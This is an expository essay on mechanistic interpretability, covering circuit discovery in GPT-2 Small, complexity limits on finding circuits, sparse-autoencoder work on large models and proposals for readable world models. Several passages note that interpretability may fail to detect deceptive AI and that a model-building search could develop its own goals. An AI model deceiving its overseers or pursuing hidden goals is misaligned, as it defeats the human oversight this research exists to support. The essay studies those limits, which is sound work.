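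A well-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When they fixed the other heads at average values, these 26 heads kept about 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

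Such a test can hide differences between examples. Researchers usually choose a task and look for one circuit that works across all its examples. This method can't reveal when the model uses different mechanisms for different examples.

Different circuits can also pass the same test. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. It has six components, and its output is the exclusive-or of their values:

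| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂. Component 1 alone gives the same output, and so do components 2 and 4 together. Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 reproduce the network exactly. Five of these contain no smaller set that works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's. In the toy network, "it copies x₂" describes the behaviour perfectly but leaves out most of what the network computes.

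### How hard circuits are to find

A commenter named Beren argued, in reply to the 2022 post, that networks should be much easier to study than brains. Researchers can read every activation, change any component and repeat an experiment on an identical copy. These are real advantages, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham prove in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) that full access doesn't by itself make circuits easy to find. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2 × 10³⁶ sets of 17 neurons, too many to test one by one even if each experiment is quick.

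Their proof turns a known hard problem into a problem about circuits. Given a list of who knows whom, the problem is to find k people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons that reproduces its output exactly when such a group exists. For a group of five, the circuit has 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits in any network would therefore also find the groups quickly, which is impossible unless P equals NP.

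*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the analysis to many other questions. It covers multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of every transformer. The table gives some of the results. "Intractable" means no method can answer the question for every network in polynomial time, unless P equals NP.

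| Question | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output? | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder |
| Can removing a small set of neurons change the output? | Intractable | Intractable |
| How many small circuits reproduce the output? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output and has at least one neuron it can't do without | Tractable | Unknown |
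| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not another? | Tractable | Unknown |

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. Approximating it is also hard, because no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

These findings help explain why practical methods give mixed results. Many start from the whole network and remove one component at a time if doing so barely changes the output. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, such a method can remove component 6, which is always 0. It then stops at five components, because removing any one of them changes the output, even though component 1 alone would be enough. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that these methods tend to find circuits with at least one essential neuron and an unknown number of unnecessary ones.

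A circuit that works on the examples a researcher tested may fail on others. Hadad and colleagues use programs that can prove a circuit's output stays close to the network's over a continuous range of inputs. In their experiments on image-recognition networks, extremely small changes to the input could break circuits that researchers had checked only on samples. Proofs take more work than testing samples, especially for small circuits. For a network with a million components, finding a circuit with one essential component takes about 20 checks, but ensuring that every component is essential may take on the order of a trillion, and each check can be slow.

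The worst-case proof uses networks built to encode puzzles about groups of acquaintances, and training might produce networks whose circuits are easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also show that the search for a small circuit on known inputs can be translated into a standard logic problem, for which existing methods often work well in practice. People seldom need the smallest circuit, and could still learn what they want to know from one with a few unnecessary neurons.

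### What researchers have recovered from large models

In large models, the useful parts usually aren't single neurons. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) explains this by superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. One neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts. To separate these concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations at each moment as a combination of a few features from a very large list.

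In 2024, OpenAI researchers broke GPT-4's activations down into 16 million features. They then replaced some of the model's activations with versions rebuilt from these features. GPT-4 could still predict text, which suggests that the features had captured much of what the model used, but it predicted only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use, by drawing an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph shows which features contributed to the answer and how they influenced one another. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful cases covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) also describes the circuit maps from this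 kind of work as partial.

The two results measure different things, so together they don't show how much of a model's behaviour people now understand. The GPT-4 figure measures how much information the features keep, not whether anyone understands them. The figure of a quarter depends on which prompts the researchers chose and on their own judgement of what counts as insight.

There is better evidence that some circuits are not accidents of one training run. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that similar circuits recur in models of different kinds and sizes. One example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. But a July 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still reports a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour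 in GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced models. Switching components off gives strong evidence of what they do, but takes too long in a large model. Faster methods only estimate the effects and are less reliable.

Ball quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who suggests that most of a network's features could be too rare for researchers to detect. If a feature is active once in a billion words, a researcher would have to run the model on billions of words to see it more than a few times. Olah adds that rarity makes these features less important, but a rare feature could matter a great deal in an emergency.

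Even when researchers find the parts, there can be too many for a person to examine. Spending one minute on each of ten million features would take someone about 19 years without sleep. *ADAG* (2026) describes a method for automating this work. It groups features that play similar roles in an attribution graph, then uses a language model to describe each group and test the description. People can read these descriptions, but they have to rely on one model to describe another accurately.

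Researchers remain divided on interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes a quickly growing number of successes in the field and continued scepticism outside it. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues against the view, once held by its author, that interpretability is a route to highly reliable safeguards.

### A small model can be harder to read

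Making a predictor smaller can make it harder to understand. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study this in *AI in a vat* for world models, here meaning simulated environments for testing AI agents before release. An agent sees only the outcomes of its actions, so it can't distinguish two simulations that give the same outcome probabilities for every sequence of actions. Its testers can therefore choose between them based on other properties, such as size or clarity.

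Consider a world that shows the agent a card with two random digits, each 0 or 1. At the next step the agent may ask for either digit of that card, but not both, and it receives the answer together with a new card. An ordinary world model needs four states, one for each card: 00, 01, 10 and 11. But three are enough if the model may use negative probabilities. It can represent 11 as

(01) + (10) − (00).

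The chance that the first digit is 1 is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the chance that the second digit is 1 is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Both answers are right. But nobody can run this model by choosing a state at random, because no state can occur with a probability of −1. Also, none of its states corresponds to the card 11.

Rosas and colleagues prove that models of this kind can always be reduced to the smallest possible number of states, while ordinary ones sometimes can't, but the resulting model's inner workings are opaque. For testers who want to know what an agent could learn, they recommend the epsilon-transducer, which is an epsilon-machine for processes with inputs. It is the smallest model that always lets an agent work out the transducer's current state from past actions and outcomes. In the card world it has the four obvious states. Testers who want to trace a bad outcome back to its causes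 would instead need a model that can run backwards, which only some models can do.

These theorems are about ideal models, so they don't show that trained networks use negative probabilities. But a network's activations can be negative, and ordinary training doesn't reward interpretable states. If memory were scarce enough, training might produce the smaller, less interpretable model.

### Building a separate, readable world model

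*Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes building a readable predictor from the start instead of deciphering an existing one. The predictor would be a world model with enough knowledge to help with problems such as making advanced AI safe, but it wouldn't be part of an agent with its own goals. It would be written in symbols, like a computer program. Reading it would be like studying a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

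Earlier attempts to make machines learn with symbols mostly failed. Ruthenis attributes this to the difficulty of searching symbolic structures for the right one. The new programme would require only the finished model to be symbolic, so the process that produces it could use neural networks.

The programme requires the universe to be "well-abstracting", meaning that people can break it down into steps, each simple enough to hold in mind once they know the earlier ones. Ruthenis's main evidence is that people already do this when they understand a body through its organs and cells, or an economy through its firms and markets. In the terms of the natural abstraction hypothesis, a system's low-level parts are roughly independent once its high-level state is known.

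Simon recognised that people may overlook systems they can't analyse, so this evidence may be biased. The success of science shows that much of the world can be broken down in this way, but it doesn't show that everything a powerful predictor would need can be broken down too.

To find the structure, Ruthenis would search for the shortest description of a large body of data in a language such as Python. A short description avoids repetition, so it should state what many details have in common only once, and these shared facts would be the high-level concepts. If Python described the world poorly, the description could define a better language. A neural network would be too long a definition, because every weight would add to its length. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that people could follow.

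However, the shortest description may contain no high-level concepts. If the laws of physics and the starting state are both simple, a program containing only these could generate the whole history, and adding concepts such as cells or economies would make the program longer. Ruthenis replies that an exact starting state may need ever more digits as the history gets longer. In that case, new details keep emerging as if at random, and high-level patterns save space by summarising them. This might be true of the universe, but not of every process. For example, with enough computing, Finzi and colleagues' best model of rule 54 applied the short rule instead of learned patterns.

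A short description can also be hard to use. Wolfram points out that every system with simple rules and a simple starting state has one, including rule 30. A process is reducible only if a short computation can derive the feature of interest from the description. Ruthenis argues that translating a program into another programming language adds only a fixed length, but this doesn't limit the work of finding or reading the translated program. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every dataset, so the programme would have to rely on a good approximation. Ruthenis points to people, who learn useful models of the world with reasonable effort, but those models are far from complete and probably far from the shortest.

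Ruthenis divides the remaining work into three problems. The first is to learn a high-level concept from many examples of the details beneath it, which Ruthenis considers well developed in theory. The second is to recognise a concept when it appears in different details. In the Game of Life, for example, a small pattern called a glider moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells contains it. The third is to sort raw data into examples of the same thing, which is difficult because a learner needs the concept to sort the examples it would learn that concept from. In 2025, Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for solving this third problem, but hoped the whole programme would take three to five years.

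The finished model might also be dangerous. Producing it would take a powerful search, and Ruthenis acknowledges that the search could develop its own goals or that the model could contain simulated agents with goals. Ruthenis is cautiously optimistic that a model can be kept free of them, but says that if this proves too hard, it could be a reason to end the programme early.
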